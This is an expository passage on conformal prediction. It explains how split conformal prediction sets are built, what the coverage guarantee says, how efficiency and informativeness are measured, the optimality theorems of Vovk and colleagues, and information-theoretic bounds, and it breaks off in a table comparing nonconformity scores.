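# Judging distribution-free prediction sets by coverage, set size and informativeness

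## How prediction sets are built and what is measured about them

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that turns a model's single guess into a set of possible answers. For example, it might turn an image classifier's label "fox" into the list "fox, dog". The user decides in advance how often such lists may leave out the right label. The method requires no assumptions about the shape of the data's distribution or the quality of the classifier, so statisticians call it distribution-free. Alexander Gammerman, Vladimir Vovk and Vladimir Vapnik published an early form of it in 1998, and researchers have since used it in healthcare, in control systems and on language models.

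Conformal prediction has many versions, and choosing between them requires comparing their prediction sets, the sets of labels they return for each input. Coverage is how often the set contains the true label, average set size is how many labels it holds on average, and the singleton rate is how often it gives a definite answer by holding exactly one label. The mathematics of conformal prediction determines the coverage. The other two measures depend on the builder's choices, and a choice that improves one can worsen the other.

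### Building a set

The most widely used version is split conformal prediction, which Harris Papadopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2002. The builder divides the labelled data into two parts and trains a base classifier on one of them. Any model will do, so long as it gives each label an estimated probability. The other part, the calibration set, stays out of training. Write n for the number of examples in the calibration set and α for the target error rate, the share of prediction sets that may miss the true label. The remaining steps, which Angelopoulos and Bates (2022), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, set out as a general recipe, come to this:

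1. Choose a score, a number that is high when a label fits an input badly. (The literature calls it a nonconformity score.)
2. Compute the score of every calibration example, using its true label. This gives n numbers.
3. Sort the n numbers and take the ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉-th smallest as the threshold. The brackets mean "round up to a whole number".
4. For a new input, compute the score of every possible label, and keep each label whose score is at or below the threshold.

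A simple score for classification, often called the hinge score or inverse probability, is one minus the estimated probability of the label. A label with an estimated probability of 0.9 has a score of 0.1, and one with a probability of 0.05 has a score of 0.95.

Suppose a classifier sorts photographs into cat, dog, fox and wolf, and the calibration set holds nine photographs. The classifier gives their true labels probabilities of 0.97, 0.93, 0.90, 0.84, 0.75, 0.66, 0.52, 0.38 and 0.11. The hinge scores are then 0.03, 0.07, 0.10, 0.16, 0.25, 0.34, 0.48, 0.62 and 0.89. With α = 0.2 the formula gives 10 × 0.8 = 8, so the threshold is the eighth smallest score, 0.62. Every label with an estimated probability of at least 0.38 goes into the set. With α = 0.1 the formula gives 9, the threshold rises to 0.89, and a probability of 0.11 is enough. Here is what happens to three new photographs:

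| Photograph | cat | dog | fox | wolf | Set at α = 0.2 | Set at α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.03 | cat | cat, dog |
| Half hidden | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.06 | 0.03 | cat, dog | cat, dog |
| Blurred | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.15 | (empty) | cat, dog, fox, wolf |

The blurred photograph gets an empty set at α = 0.2, because no label reaches 0.38. At α = 0.1 it gets all four labels. The rules allow both outcomes, though the empty set looks odd. For any α below 0.1, such as 0.05, the formula calls for the tenth smallest score, but there are only nine calibration examples. The convention in that case is to set the threshold to infinity and return every label for every input.

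When the data are split, examples used for calibration cannot improve the classifier. The older version, full conformal prediction, avoids the split by retraining the model for every candidate label of every new input. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, note that this makes better use of the data and can give narrower predictions, but retraining a large model this often takes far too much computation. Most people therefore split the data in practice.

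### The guarantee and the reason for it

Zhang and Bates (2026), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Quantify Information Gain*, state the guarantee in its usual two-sided form. Let C(X) be the prediction set for a new input X with true label Y. If the calibration examples and the new example are exchangeable, and no two scores tie, then

1 − α ≤ P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n+1).

Exchangeability means that the examples are equally likely to appear in any order. Independent draws from one distribution satisfy this, and so do draws without replacement from a fixed pool. The condition is somewhat weaker than independence. Angelopoulos and colleagues give the example of two binary values whose joint outcomes (0,1) and (1,0) have probability 3/8 each, while (0,0) and (1,1) have probability 1/8 each. Knowing one value helps in guessing the other, so they are not independent, but swapping them doesn't change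 the probabilities. If, for instance, a builder calibrates on winter photographs and then applies the classifier to summer ones, the condition fails and the guarantee no longer holds.

The proof ranks the nine calibration scores together with a tenth, the score of the new input's true label. The tenth score is unknown because the true label is unknown, but the proof depends only on its rank. Because the ten examples are exchangeable and the same function produced all ten scores, the tenth score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 (smallest) to 10 (largest). The true label enters the prediction set exactly when its score is at or below the eighth smallest calibration score. Without ties, this happens exactly when its rank among all ten is 8 or lower, which has probability 8/10.

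The same count gives a coverage probability of ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉/(n+1) for any n. This is never below 1 − α and exceeds it by less than 1/(n+1). With ties, the lower bound still holds, but coverage can be higher.

The "+1" counts the new example, which also takes a place in the ranking. Suppose α were 1/3. Covering two thirds of the nine calibration examples would mean using the sixth smallest score, which gives a 6/10 chance of covering the new label, below the target of 2/3. The formula gives 10 × 2/3 ≈ 6.67, which rounds up to 7, and using the seventh smallest score raises the chance to 7/10.

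This argument holds however poor the score is. Angelopoulos and Bates give the example of a score that is pure random noise. The sets then contain a random selection of labels, just large enough to reach the required coverage, and are useless. The guarantee also holds for a poor classifier, but the sets are large.

The argument does require the builder to fix the score before using the calibration set. Reusing the training examples for calibration would break the argument, because a classifier tends to fit the examples it trained on better than new ones, so the new example's score would too often rank near the top. An exercise by Angelopoulos and colleagues describes a less obvious mistake, in which a builder calibrates two regression models and keeps the one with the smaller error on the calibration set. The choice then depends on the calibration examples but not on the new one, so they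 are no longer treated alike, and coverage of 1 − α is no longer guaranteed.

### What the guarantee does not promise

The probability in the guarantee is averaged over random draws of both the calibration set and the new input, so the bound may fail for a particular calibration set or a particular input.

To show how coverage can vary with the input, Angelopoulos and Bates imagine a population in which 90% of people belong to group A and 10% to group B. The prediction sets always contain the true label for people in A and never for people in B, so overall coverage still meets the 90% target. When there are only a few groups and they are known, a builder can fix the failure in group B by computing a separate threshold for each group.

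A stronger goal is coverage of 1 − α at every single input. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that no informative method can guarantee this for every distribution when inputs vary continuously, so that no exact input has a positive chance of recurring. Suppose a method did guarantee it. For any input x and label y, the data's distribution can be altered slightly so that the pair (x, y) appears with a small probability ε. Under the altered distribution, y is the right label at x, so the method must include it there with probability at least 1 − α. But as ε shrinks to zero, calibration samples from the two distributions become indistinguishable, so the method must also include y at x with probability at least 1 − α under the original distribution. This holds for every label, right or wrong. Returning every label with probability 1 − α and none otherwise would do just as well. The theorem applies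 to every distribution with such inputs, including well-behaved ones, so a better choice of score cannot avoid it. Practical methods can therefore only approximate coverage at every input.

Coverage is also averaged over calibration sets. Two teams that calibrate the same classifier on different samples get different thresholds and different long-run coverage, one perhaps a little above 1 − α and the other a little below. This spread shrinks as the calibration set grows. Boman (2026), in *Benchmarking non-conformity score functions in conformal prediction*, concludes that one cannot state the probability that a particular prediction set contains the true label. For the blurred photograph, the empty set at α = 0.2 is certain to be wrong and the set of all four labels at α = 0.1 is certain to be right, so the figures of 80% and 90% describe the procedure over many uses rather than either set.

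### Coverage, average set size and singleton rate

To evaluate a method, researchers run it on m test examples that took no part in training or calibration. Write xᵢ for the i-th test input, yᵢ for its true label, and |C(xᵢ)| for the number of labels in its prediction set. The expression 1[…] equals 1 when the statement in the brackets is true and 0 when it is false. In the definitions of Melki, Diallo and colleagues (2024), in *The Penalized Inverse Probability Measure for Conformal Classification*, the three measures are:

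coverage = (1/m) Σᵢ 1[yᵢ ∈ C(xᵢ)]

average set size = (1/m) Σᵢ |C(xᵢ)|

singleton rate = (1/m) Σᵢ 1[|C(xᵢ)| = 1]

If all three photographs in the table show cats, then at α = 0.2 the coverage is 2/3, the average set size is (1 + 2 + 0)/3 = 1.0, and the singleton rate is 1/3. At α = 0.1 the coverage is 3/3, the average set size is 2.67, and the singleton rate is zero.

Boman argues that, because the guarantee fixes coverage in advance, observed coverage can deviate from 1 − α only through chance or a faulty implementation, and that authors need not report it as a measure of merit. Angelopoulos and Bates similarly treat it as a test for bugs, and recommend computing it over many random splits of the data. Using coverage as a check on the implementation seems right when it is averaged over all inputs and exchangeability holds. Methods then have to be compared by average set size and singleton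 rate, since a method that returned every label for every input would have perfect coverage but no value.

Both of these measures also depend on the classifier and on α. An accurate classifier gives small sets under almost any score, so a difference in average set size between two papers is weak evidence about their scores unless they use the same classifier. Boman therefore suggests tying α to the classifier's accuracy, for example by setting it to half the error rate. It is cleaner to fix the classifier and vary only the score, as the comparisons of scores mostly do.

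Empty sets become common when the target error rate α is well above the classifier's own error rate. Suppose a classifier's top label is right 97% of the time, and α = 0.2 with the hinge score. Every non-empty set contains the top label, so coverage would be at least 97% if no sets were empty. For coverage to fall to 80%, at least 17% of the sets must be empty. These empty sets lower the average set size, which makes the method look better on that measure, but they don't add to the singleton rate. The average size of exactly 1.0 for the three photographs at α = 0.2 is an artefact of an empty set, since only one of the three sets holds one label. The problem mostly disappears at small α, because an empty set always misses the true label and few misses are allowed.

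The singleton rate matters for practical reasons. Melki and colleagues work on a tractor-mounted machine that recognises and sprays weeds. The machine can decide whether to spray from a set with one label, but not from one that contains both a crop and a weed. They add that the ideal method would return only singletons and still keep its coverage, but that this is impossible in practice. That is true when the target coverage is higher than the classifier's accuracy. With the hinge score, a singleton is always the classifier's top label, so the coverage of a method that returns only singletons cannot exceed that accuracy. If the user accepts the classifier's error rate, returning the top label every time is enough.

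A singleton can also be wrong, and the formula uses only the number of labels in a set, not whether they are correct. Aleksandrova and Chertov (2021), in *How Nonconformity Functions and Difficulty of Datasets Impact the Efficiency of Conformal*, found data sets on which only about half of the singletons contained the true label, and warn that a high singleton rate is then misleading.

### Two words with several meanings

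The literature has no settled vocabulary for any of this, and a reader who moves between papers can easily mistake one measure for another.

In *Criteria of efficiency for conformal prediction*, Vovk, Nouretdinov and colleagues (2016) use "efficiency" to mean the narrowness of prediction sets "in some sense", and study ten ways to make that sense precise. One is the average number of labels per set. Another is the share of sets with more than one label, where smaller is better. If no set is empty, that share is one minus the singleton rate, so a measure that other authors would class as informativeness counts here as efficiency. A further criterion counts only the labels beyond the first, since even an excellent method can't be expected to return empty sets. Vovk and his colleagues also view empty sets more favourably than most authors do. They call a singleton ideal, a set with several labels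 inefficient, and an empty set "superefficient". If two methods have the same share of multiple-label sets, they prefer the one with more empty sets. This preference seems reasonable because the guarantee caps the total number of misses, and an empty set at least shows the user that the input is unusual.

Aleksandrova and Chertov likewise place average set size and the singleton rate together under "efficiency". Melki and colleagues separate them, calling the average size "efficiency" and the singleton rate "informativeness". They also want efficiency to be high, which is confusing because a high average size is bad. Zhang and Bates avoid this confusion by calling expected set size "inefficiency".

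The meaning of "informative" also varies. Angelopoulos and colleagues describe smaller sets as "more informative", with no special role for singletons. Zhang and Bates build prediction sets from a basic input, such as a low-resolution image, then rebuild them with the missing detail added. They measure the information in that detail by how much the average set size falls. This measure gives the same weight to cutting a set from nine labels to eight as to cutting it from two to one, whereas only the second cut raises the singleton rate.

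From here on, a more efficient method is one with a smaller average set size. Informativeness means how close a set comes to giving a single answer, and is measured by the singleton rate unless stated otherwise.

In regression, where the answer is a number and not a label, the distinction mostly disappears. The simplest score is the distance between the model's prediction and the true value. If the eighth smallest of nine such distances is 2.1 degrees, a temperature forecast of 15 degrees becomes the interval from 12.9 to 17.1. Other scores let the interval widen where the data are noisier. An interval of any positive length contains infinitely many values, so there are no singletons to count, and interval length has to stand in for both efficiency and informativeness. A shorter interval is smaller and tells the user more. (Whether the shortest intervals on average are also the best ones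 for each input is a separate matter, because a method can be short where it should be long.)

### Two methods on ten inputs

With labels, the two measures can disagree even when coverage is equal. Suppose a researcher tests two methods on the same ten inputs, using the same classifier, which chooses among ten labels. Each method's sets contain the true label for nine of the ten inputs. Method A returns two labels for every input. Method B returns one label for six inputs and four labels for each of the other four.

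| | Sets returned | Coverage | Average set size | Singleton rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | ten sets of two labels | 90% | 2.0 | 0% |
| Method B | six singletons, four sets of four labels | 90% | 2.2 | 60% |

Method A is more efficient and Method B is more informative. Which is better?

The methods can be compared by how many labels a person would have to check. If the person checks every label, Method A requires 20 checks and Method B requires 22. If the person accepts singletons without checking them, Method A still requires 20 but Method B requires 16. However, one of Method B's sets misses the true label, and the table does not record which one. If it is one of the six singletons, the person would accept a wrong label.

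## Theorems on which sets are best under each criterion

Method A had the smaller sets and Method B gave more single answers. With three or more labels, sometimes no score can do best on both measures, even if its builder knows the true probability of every label. Vovk and colleagues showed this by working out the best way to rank labels under each of ten criteria. The ranking that minimises the average set size differs from the one that minimises the share of sets with several labels.

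### The ten criteria

Five of the criteria depend on α, and the other five don't because they use p-values instead of sets. The p-value of a candidate label measures how well it fits compared with the calibration examples. In the earlier example with the sharp photograph and nine calibration scores, the label "cat" has an estimated probability of 0.80, so its hinge score is 0.20. Five of the nine calibration scores are higher. Counting the candidate itself makes six out of ten, so the p-value of "cat" is 0.6. Similarly, "dog" gets 0.2, and "fox" and "wolf" get 0.1 each. The prediction set consists of the labels whose p-values exceed α, so it is "cat" alone at α = 0.2 and "cat, dog" at α = 0.1, as before.

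Each criterion in the table is an average over the test inputs, and smaller values are always better. The last column gives the ranking that Vovk and his colleagues proved best for both criteria in the row.

| Criterion at a given α | Counterpart without α | Best ranking |
|---|---|---|
| N: number of labels in the set | S: sum of all the p-values | Conditional probability |
| M: share of sets with more than one label | U: second-largest p-value | Signed predictability |
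| E: number of labels beyond the first | F: sum of the p-values except the largest | Modified conditional probability |
| OM: share of sets that contain a false label | OU: largest p-value of a false label | Modified signed predictability |
| OE: number of false labels in the set | OF: sum of the p-values of the false labels | Conditional probability |

N is the average set size, and M is used in place of the singleton rate. The O in the names of four criteria stands for "observed", because these criteria use the true label of the test example.

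The two criteria in each row share a best ranking because one is the other added up over every α. A label stays in the set as long as α is below its p-value. The sharp photograph has four labels in its set for α below 0.1, two for α between 0.1 and 0.2, one for α between 0.2 and 0.6, and none above that. Weighting each size by the width of its range gives 0.4 + 0.2 + 0.4 = 1.0, which is also the sum of its four p-values. A ranking that gives the smallest average set at every α therefore also gives the smallest average sum of p-values.

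The same sets are also best under both N and OE. The true label is in the set with probability 1 − α whatever the ranking, so the average number of false labels is the average set size minus 1 − α. At 90% coverage, methods A and B average 2.0 and 2.2 labels per set, of which 1.1 and 1.3 are false.

### Why ranking by probability gives the smallest sets

The theorems concern an idealised setting with infinite training and test data, in which the builder knows the true distribution Q. This removes the error in estimating the probabilities of labels, but the labels can still be uncertain. For example, a blurred photograph may show a dog half the time and a fox otherwise, and no amount of data changes that. In this setting, only the order in which a score places the pairs of input and label matters, so one can speak of rankings instead of scores.

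Vovk and colleagues also let the method toss a weighted coin to decide whether to include a label exactly on the threshold, so that the error rate is exactly α. Without the coin toss, finding the smallest sets can become a hard combinatorial problem of finding which probabilities add up to the permitted error.

Their first theorem says that ranking labels by conditional probability, written Q(y | x), minimises the average set size at every α. The argument runs as follows:

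1. Start with every label in every set. Coverage is 100% and the sets are as large as possible.
2. Removing label y from the set of input x lowers the average set size by Q(x), the share of inputs that look like x.
3. The removal also costs something. It raises the error rate by Q(x) × Q(y | x), the share of cases in which the input is x and the true label is y.
4. The saving per unit of error is therefore 1/Q(y | x), which is largest for the least probable labels.
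5. So remove labels in order of increasing probability, across all inputs at once, until the errors add up to α. If the last removal would overshoot, make it only part of the time.

Suppose half of all photographs are sharp, with label probabilities of 0.96, 0.03 and 0.01, and half are blurred, with 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Let α be 0.1. Removing the two unlikely labels from the sharp photographs uses up 0.02 of the permitted error. The next cheapest label is the one with probability 0.2 on the blurred photographs. Removing it every time would cost 0.10, and only 0.08 is left, so the method removes it 80% of the time. Sharp photographs end up with one label and blurred ones with 2.2 on average, which makes 1.6 overall. Coverage is 96% on the sharp photographs and 84% on the blurred ones. (Insisting on 90% for each kind would raise the average to about 1.72.)

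Vovk and his colleagues get the same result from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical theorem about statistical tests. They treat leaving a label out as rejecting the hypothesis that it came from the true distribution. The chance of rejecting wrongly is the error rate α. The alternative hypothesis is that the label was picked uniformly at random from the K possible ones. The chance of rejecting under that alternative, called the power of the test, is the average fraction of labels left out, so the average set size equals K × (1 − power). By the lemma, the most powerful test rejects wherever the alternative is most probable relative to the original hypothesis. Since the alternative gives every label the same probability, this test rejects the labels with the lowest Q(y | x).

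(As printed, the first theorem lists E among the criteria with this best ranking. The calculation in its proof concerns OE, and a later theorem gives E a different ranking, so OE is what the authors meant.)

The hinge score produces exactly this ranking when the classifier's estimated probabilities are correct, which they never are in practice. The theorem is therefore a reason to expect the hinge score to give small sets on average with a good classifier, but depending on the classifier's errors, another score could give smaller average sets.

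### Why fewer multiple answers need another ranking

Under criterion M, a set of two labels is as bad as a set of ten, so removing one label from a set of three gains nothing. The method has to remove all but one, and keeping the most probable label adds the least error. If f(x) is the probability of that label, reducing the set for x to a singleton lowers the share of multiple sets by Q(x) and adds Q(x) × (1 − f(x)) to the error rate. The added error per unit of reduction is therefore smallest for the inputs with the highest f(x), so the method should reduce those sets first, each in one step.

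The signed predictability ranking does this by giving the top label of each input the value f(x) and every other label the value −f(x), then removing labels from the lowest value up. It removes surplus labels first from the most predictable inputs and last from the least predictable. If α is large enough to reduce every set to a single label, the method uses the remaining error allowance to empty sets, starting with the least predictable inputs. An optimal method under M therefore never returns both empty sets and sets with several labels at the same α.

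The two rankings conflict in an example from the paper. It has one kind of input and three labels with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. The inputs could be equally blurred photographs, each showing a wolf, a fox or a dog. The target error rate is 0.2.

Ranking by conditional probability removes "wolf" first. This uses all of the permitted error of 0.2, so every photograph gets the set "fox, dog", which contains the true label with probability 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8.

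Signed predictability gives "wolf" and "fox" the same value, −0.5, so the method keeps or removes them together. Removing both every time would lower coverage by 0.5, but the method can lower it by only 0.2. It therefore returns "dog" alone for 0.2/0.5 = 40% of the photographs and all three labels for the other 60%. The average size is 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 3 = 2.2. The sets of three always contain the true label and the singletons contain it half the time, so coverage is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8.

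| Ranking | Sets returned | Coverage | Average set size | Singleton rate | Sets with a false label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional probability | always "fox, dog" | 80% | 2.0 | 0% | 100% |
| Signed predictability | "dog" 40%, all three labels 60% | 80% | 2.2 | 40% | 80% |
| Modified signed predictability | no label 20%, all three labels 80% | 80% | 2.4 | 0% | 80% |

The criteria that don't depend on α disagree in the same way. Signed predictability gives a smaller average second-largest p-value than conditional probability (0.25 versus 0.35) but a larger average sum of p-values (1.25 versus 1.20). In this example, the gap in average set size is widest at α = 0.2 and disappears at α = 0.5, where both rankings return "dog" every time.

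The extra singletons have no value in this example. The photographs are all alike, so a weighted coin decides which of them get the single answer "dog". "Dog" is right half the time, whether the method returns it alone or returns all three labels. All the errors fall on the singletons, and a user who treated a singleton as settled would be wrong half the time. When inputs differ, signed predictability does better because it assigns singletons to the most predictable inputs first. But it continues to assign them to less and less predictable inputs until it has used up the permitted error.

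The modified signed predictability ranking in the last row of the table is best for OM, the share of sets that contain a false label. It follows signed predictability where the top label has a probability above one half, and otherwise treats all labels as equal. For these photographs it returns either all the labels or none, depending on the coin. No method can do better on OM at this α, although these sets carry no information about the photograph.

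Criterion E, the number of labels beyond the first, leads to a smaller departure from ranking by conditional probability. The best ranking still orders labels by probability, but the top label of each input is removed only after all the lower-ranked labels of every input. Vovk and his colleagues illustrate the difference with two equally common inputs whose three labels all have a probability close to 1/3, at α = 2/3. With plain conditional probability, one input gets an empty set and the other gets two labels. With the modified ranking, each input gets one label. The average size is 1.0 in both cases, but only the modified ranking avoids surplus labels. An error rate of two thirds is far higher than those used in practice, and at small α the two rankings mostly remove the same labels.

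### Two labels, and the comparison with scoring rules

The conflict disappears when there are only two labels. Removing all the surplus labels then means removing one label, whose probability is 1 − f(x), so removing the least probable labels first is the same policy as starting with the most predictable inputs. Some of the criteria also coincide, because a set of two labels has exactly one surplus label, and the ten reduce to six. Each of the six has an optimal ranking that agrees with conditional probability. In the idealised setting, someone building a classifier that only separates crops from weeds therefore doesn't need to worry about this conflict.

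For larger problems, Vovk and colleagues call a criterion "probabilistic" if conditional probability is the best ranking under it. N, S, OE and OF qualify. They compare the others to improper scoring rules. A scoring rule is a formula for penalising probability forecasts. It is proper if forecasters always do best on average by reporting what they believe. Penalising the distance between the forecast and the outcome, coded as 0 or 1, is improper. A forecaster who believes in a 70% chance of rain expects a penalty of 0.42 for forecasting 70% but only 0.30 for forecasting rain with certainty. Criterion M similarly rewards a builder for discarding knowledge. Signed predictability gives "fox" and "wolf" the same value however much they differ in probability. It also picks a winner arbitrarily when two labels tie for the top.

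Fedorova's 2014 doctoral thesis, *Conformal Prediction and Testing under On-line Compression Models*, contains an earlier version of this work and uses the headings "proper" and "improper" for the two groups of criteria. The 2016 paper recommends the probabilistic criteria over the more usual ones, but it allows that some of the others could conceivably still prove useful, and it drops those words to avoid condemning them.

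That restraint seems right, because the analogy shows that M is a poor test of whether a score reflects the true probabilities, not that it is a poor goal. Cutting a set from five labels to two doesn't help a spraying machine that can act only on singletons, so its owner may reasonably accept larger sets in some cases to get more singletons in others. Researchers have since built practical scores for that purpose. But the example of the three labels shows that the extra singletons must be right often enough to act on.

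### Whether the choice of criterion matters on real data

Vovk and colleagues tested two of the criteria, U and OF, on images of handwritten digits, with 7,291 images for training and 2,007 for testing. They estimated probabilities from nearest neighbours. For example, if 18 of the 20 training images most similar to a new one show a "4", the estimate for "4" is 0.9. They used these estimates to build two rankings, one by conditional probability and one by signed predictability. For a third ranking, they divided the distance to the nearest images of other digits by the distance to the nearest images of the same digit. They ran each ranking with two measures of the distance between images.

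The results matched the theorems for the rankings they cover. Conditional probability did better on OF and signed predictability did better on U, except when the number of neighbours was so small that the estimates were unreliable. But the ranking by distance ratios beat both on both criteria when it used few neighbours and the better of the two distance measures. Finding a score that suited the data mattered more here than matching the score to the criterion. That could not have happened in the idealised setting, where no score can beat the true probabilities on OF.

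Smirnov (2023), in *Coverage vs Acceptance-Error Curves for Conformal Classification Models*, computed the five criteria that don't depend on α for one conformal method on 20 public data sets and found them highly correlated. S had a correlation of 0.98 with U, 0.94 with OU and, after rounding, 1 with F. Smirnov concludes that none of the five adds much to the others.

This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the correlations are across data sets with the method held fixed. They mainly show that easy data sets are easy by every measure, not whether the criteria would rank two methods the same way on the same data, which is what someone choosing between methods needs to know. The correlations also depend heavily on one data set, audiology (hearing diagnoses), where S is 7.4. S is below 1 on the other 19, and a single point that extreme can push a correlation towards 1. Among those 19,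 the criteria sometimes clearly disagree. For example, soybean scores better than hepatitis on U (0.024 against 0.055) but worse on S (0.699 against 0.608).

### Set size as a bound on uncertainty in bits

Counting labels is a crude way to measure how far a set settles a question. Information theory offers a finer unit, the bit, which is the information in the answer to one yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. The conditional entropy H(Y | X) is the average number of bits still missing once the input is known. For labels with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 it is

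0.2 × log₂(1/0.2) + 0.3 × log₂(1/0.3) + 0.5 × log₂(1/0.5) ≈ 1.49 bits.

Three equally likely labels would give log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits, the most that three labels can have.

Correia, Massoli and colleagues (2024), in *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Conformal Prediction*, connected this quantity to prediction sets. They noticed that conformal prediction solves the same problem as list decoding, a technique from communications in which the receiver of a garbled message returns a short list of what the sender may have meant. Inequalities for list decoding then carry over. With K labels, n calibration examples and α below 0.5, one of their bounds reads

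H(Y | X) ≤ h(α) + α × E[log₂(K − |C(X)|) | miss] + (1 − α + 1/(n+1)) × E[log₂ |C(X)| | hit],

where h(α) = −α log₂ α − (1 − α) log₂(1 − α), and E[… | hit] is the average over the cases in which the set contains the true label.

The bound corresponds to identifying the true label in two stages. Learning whether the set contains the label provides about h(α) bits. Identifying the label then takes at most log₂ |C(X)| more bits if it is in the set, and at most log₂(K − |C(X)|) more if it is one of the K − |C(X)| labels outside.

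Suppose there are four labels, α = 0.1 and n = 999, so that h(α) ≈ 0.469 and the last factor is 0.901. If every set holds two labels, the bound is

0.469 + 0.1 × log₂ 2 + 0.901 × log₂ 2 = 1.47 bits,

compared with 2 bits for four equally likely labels. If every set were a singleton, the bound would be 0.469 + 0.1 × log₂ 3 + 0 ≈ 0.63 bits.

Now let half the sets be singletons and half hold three labels, with a 10% error rate in each half. The average size is still 2.0. The bound falls to 0.469 + 0.079 + 0.714 ≈ 1.26 bits. The logarithm causes the difference: going from two labels to one saves a whole bit, while going from three to two saves only 0.58. Measured this way, labels near the end of the list count for less, and singletons earn a bonus that the average set size does not give them. (A looser version of the bound, which uses only the average size, gives about 1.71 bits in both cases.)

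The bonus depends on where the errors occur. For the blurred photographs of wolves, foxes and dogs, with a very large calibration set, conditional probability gives a bound of 1.52 bits, close to the true 1.49. Signed predictability produces singletons, but half of them are wrong, and its other sets contain all three labels. Its bound is 1.87 bits, which is useless because it exceeds the maximum possible for three labels.

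The entropy depends on the data, not the method, so a smaller bound means a better estimate of the uncertainty, not less uncertainty. A method can also always shrink its sets by missing the true label more often, so *Beyond Surface Statistics* (2026), which applies conformal prediction to language models, restricts the argument to methods with comparable error rates.

Correia and colleagues also trained classifiers on their bounds instead of the usual objective, and measured the average set size at 99% target coverage. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, a classifier trained in the usual way gave sets averaging 19.7 labels when labels were ranked by probability. Training on the bound above, in which a smoothed set size is the only signal, gave 40.3. A related bound that also uses the classifier's own probabilities gave 14.6. They suggest that set size alone is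 too weak a signal for training a large network from scratch. The result fits the theorem on average set size, since the smallest sets come from accurate probabilities. But when they spread the training over many separate devices, the first bound did better than the related one on the same data.

Extra knowledge about the input shrank the sets further. When the researchers revealed which of 20 broader groups each CIFAR-100 photograph belonged to, the average set size fell from 19.7 labels to 10.3. Zhang and Bates use such drops in set size to measure information.

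### Set-size reduction as a measure of information

An upper bound cannot justify that use by itself, because the set size might fall for reasons largely unrelated to information. Zhang and Bates partly addressed this problem by assigning a loss to errors. Suppose each label in a set adds 1 to the loss and each miss adds 1/λ, for some λ between 0 and 1. A label with probability p should then be included if p is at least λ, since leaving it out adds p/λ to the expected loss and including it adds 1. This rule again ranks labels by conditional probability, with λ as the threshold. The lowest achievable expected loss for an input is the sum of min(1, p/λ) over its labels. For the blurred photographs and λ = 0.25, it is 1 for "dog", 1 for "fox" and 0.8 for "wolf", or 2.8 in total.

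For a given λ, the information in a new feature is the drop in this minimum loss once the feature is available. Integrating the drop over λ from 0 to 1 gives the standard measure, Shannon's mutual information. The integral of min(1, p/λ) is p − p ln p, which sums over the labels to one plus the entropy in nats. Subtracting the sum with the feature from the sum without it cancels the ones and leaves the drop in entropy, which is the mutual information.

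A conformal method with a fixed α uses one threshold without the new feature and another with it. Zhang and Bates prove that the drop in average set size lies between the information at these two thresholds, and that a degraded copy of a feature cannot shrink the sets more than the original does. Both results hold up to errors from an imperfect classifier and a finite calibration set. With few calibration examples, these errors can make a blurred feature look better than the sharp one, as happened in their experiments.

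Mutual information averages over all penalties on set size, while set-size reduction depends on the penalties near one threshold. Two features can therefore have the same mutual information but shrink the sets by different amounts. Zhang and Bates constructed such a pair for a problem with a few common classes and many rare ones. One feature separates the rare classes from each other, and the other separates the common ones. At coverage above 60%, the sets have to include rare classes, so the feature that separates the rare classes shrinks the sets more. At lower coverage, the feature that separates the common classes shrinks them more.

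Their experiments cover 11 settings. Three are synthetic, with known probabilities. Four use tables of measurements, on wine quality, human movement recorded by smartphones, printed letters and forest types. The other four use images. To compare the two measures, Zhang and Bates let each one choose features greedily: at every step it added the feature with the largest gain. They did this in 10 of the settings, because one of the synthetic ones had too few features, and averaged the resulting set sizes over all steps and over 10 random splits of the data. The target coverage was 90%. In seven of these settings the sizes were:

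| Setting | Number of labels | Chosen by set-size reduction | Chosen by mutual information | Chosen at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, common and rare classes | 40 | 2.24 | 2.45 | 3.05 |
| Synthetic, equally common classes | 50 | 11.46 | 11.47 | 12.21 |
| ImageNet photographs | 1,000 | 47.2 | 56.0 | 58.2 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 100 | 12.7 | 13.8 | 14.2 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 10 | 1.49 | 1.56 | 1.71 |
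| Printed letters | 26 | 2.75 | 2.80 | 4.46 |
| Forest types | 7 | 1.01 | 1.01 | 1.59 |

In all 10 settings, choosing features by set-size reduction gave sets no larger than choosing them by mutual information. Zhang and Bates point out that this is partly to be expected, since the first method directly targets set size, the quantity in the table. The gap is large on ImageNet, moderate on CIFAR-100 and negligible for the forest types. On the smartphone data the sets average about 0.91 labels, and at 90% coverage the average cannot fall below 0.90, so set size is almost useless there for distinguishing good features from bad ones.

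Some of the gap also comes from the classifier. To save time, Zhang and Bates trained a single model for every combination of features, and it fits some combinations better than others. When they trained a separate model for each of several small combinations on CIFAR-100, the average advantage of set-size reduction over mutual information fell from 4.1 labels to 1.9, so about half of the original difference at those early steps came from sharing one model.

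Smaller sets did not always come with a more accurate top label. In the synthetic problem with common and rare classes, the classifier's top label was correct 75.0% of the time with features chosen by set-size reduction and 76.7% of the time with features chosen by mutual information.

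## Comparisons of scoring rules on the same classifier

The theorems do not establish which score works best when a classifier's probability estimates are imperfect. Researchers have tested this by keeping the classifier fixed and changing only the score. In most of these experiments, the hinge score gives the smallest sets and the margin score gives the most singletons. So the conflict in the theorems also appears with imperfect probabilities, though there are exceptions and the size of the effect depends heavily on the data.

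### Five scores and what they depend on

The scores below need only the classifier's estimated probabilities. Here p(y) is the probability of the candidate label y, and p₁, p₂, p₃, … are the probabilities of all the labels, from highest to lowest.

| Score | Value for label y |
|---|---|
| Hinge | 1 − p(y) |
| Margin | highest probability among the other labels − p(y) |
| APS | sum of the probabilities of the labels ranked above y, plus u × p(y) |
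| RAPS | APS, plus λ × (rank of y − k) if y ranks below place k |
| PIP | 1 − p(y), plus p₁ + p₂/2 + p₃/3 + … over the labels ranked above y |

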